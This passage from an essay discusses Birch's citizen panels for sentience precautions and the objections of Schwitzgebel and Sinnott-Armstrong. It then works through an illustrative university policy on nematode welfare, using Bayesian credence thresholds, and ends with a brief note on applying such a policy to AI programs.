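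Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Birch's citizen panels would work. He suggests 150 to 450 people for each, and it is hard to see how so many could all speak and reply to one another. A smaller panel could not include every affected group. There would be time to discuss only a few options, and if experts choose those, that choice isn't democratic. Most citizens would also need to study for a long time to understand the disputes about consciousness.

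The workload could be enormous, since each policy and each kind of animal would need its own panel, which would have to meet again whenever important evidence appeared. The members would also all be human, and the two authors expect panels to protect tradition and human interests. Birch would allow, but not require, a panel to include people who represent animals or AI, which the two authors think would help only partly.

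Some of these problems look easier than others. A panel doesn't have to decide whether nematodes are sentient if scientists do that separately, although its members still need to understand how uncertain the scientists are. The panel could also deal with all the invertebrates in a laboratory at once. Human bias is harder to fix, because the panel's composition affects its decisions. The paper acknowledges that obvious alternatives, such as leaving the decision to politicians or scientists, holding a general vote or doing nothing, are unappealing too.

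### A promise about nematodes

The university could put these ideas into a written policy. The numbers here are invented, so the university would have to choose its own before seeing any results.

The university's scientists currently put the probability that nematodes are sentient at 5%. The university promises that its laboratories will kill worms by the gentlest method available whenever that method costs no more and doesn't spoil the experiment, and that they will record how many worms they kill and how. It also promises to spend a small fixed share of the worm budget on research into sentience. Nobody has to believe that worms feel pain to keep these promises.

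The university also agrees in advance on what evidence would change these commitments. One test is whether injured worms seek out a painkiller that healthy worms ignore. The scientists think there is a 30% chance that worms would do this if they are sentient, and a 3% chance if they are not. If two laboratories find this behaviour, the likelihood ratio of 10 raises the credence that worms are sentient from 5% to about 34%. If a good test doesn't find it, the credence falls to 3.7%. Above 10%, the laboratories have to buy the anaesthetic.

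Suppose the worms pass the test, and a few years later someone traces their preference to a single connection that injury switches on. The scientists now think that 20% of non-sentient worms would behave this way. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and the credence that the worms are sentient drops to 7.3%. That is below the threshold, but the duty to buy the anaesthetic can't end until a panel has checked the finding and heard the case for keeping the duty.

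The scientists who estimate the probabilities should include some who don't work on nematodes, and they should publish their disagreements. A panel of about 20 staff, students and local residents decides on precautions for all the university's invertebrates. Any three members can add an option to the agenda, so the scientists don't control it. One member has the job of arguing for the animals. The panel is small enough for its members to talk with each other, though too small to represent everyone.

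The panel meets every five years, and also within six months of any replicated finding on the agreed list, whether it counts for or against sentience. Between meetings, a laboratory can ask for an exemption because of cost. The university records cost as the reason, so that nobody later mistakes the exemption for evidence that worms feel nothing. This should prevent the second mistake the manager made when the price doubled.

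The policy must also specify what happens if the panel never meets. Minor precautions, such as a gentler way of killing the worms, should continue by default, since continuing them by mistake does little harm. Burdensome restrictions should end unless the panel renews them. For example, if the panel had delayed a trial of a river blindness drug for the sake of the worms, the delay would expire after a fixed period.

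One weakness of the policy is that the university pays the scientists and saves money if their estimates go down. It would be better if several universities shared one group of scientists, but someone would still have to notice if all the universities stopped following the policy.

A policy for small programs would need different tests, because a programmer can build in almost any marker on the list. The university could ask researchers to report markers that a program developed without anyone designing them, and let students write ordinary learning programs without asking permission. It would probably also need to review the policy more often, because programs may change a lot in five years while nematodes will stay much the same. Birch's "run-ahead principle" is that AI regulation should stay ahead of the risks from current technology by considering where the technology might credibly go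 next.
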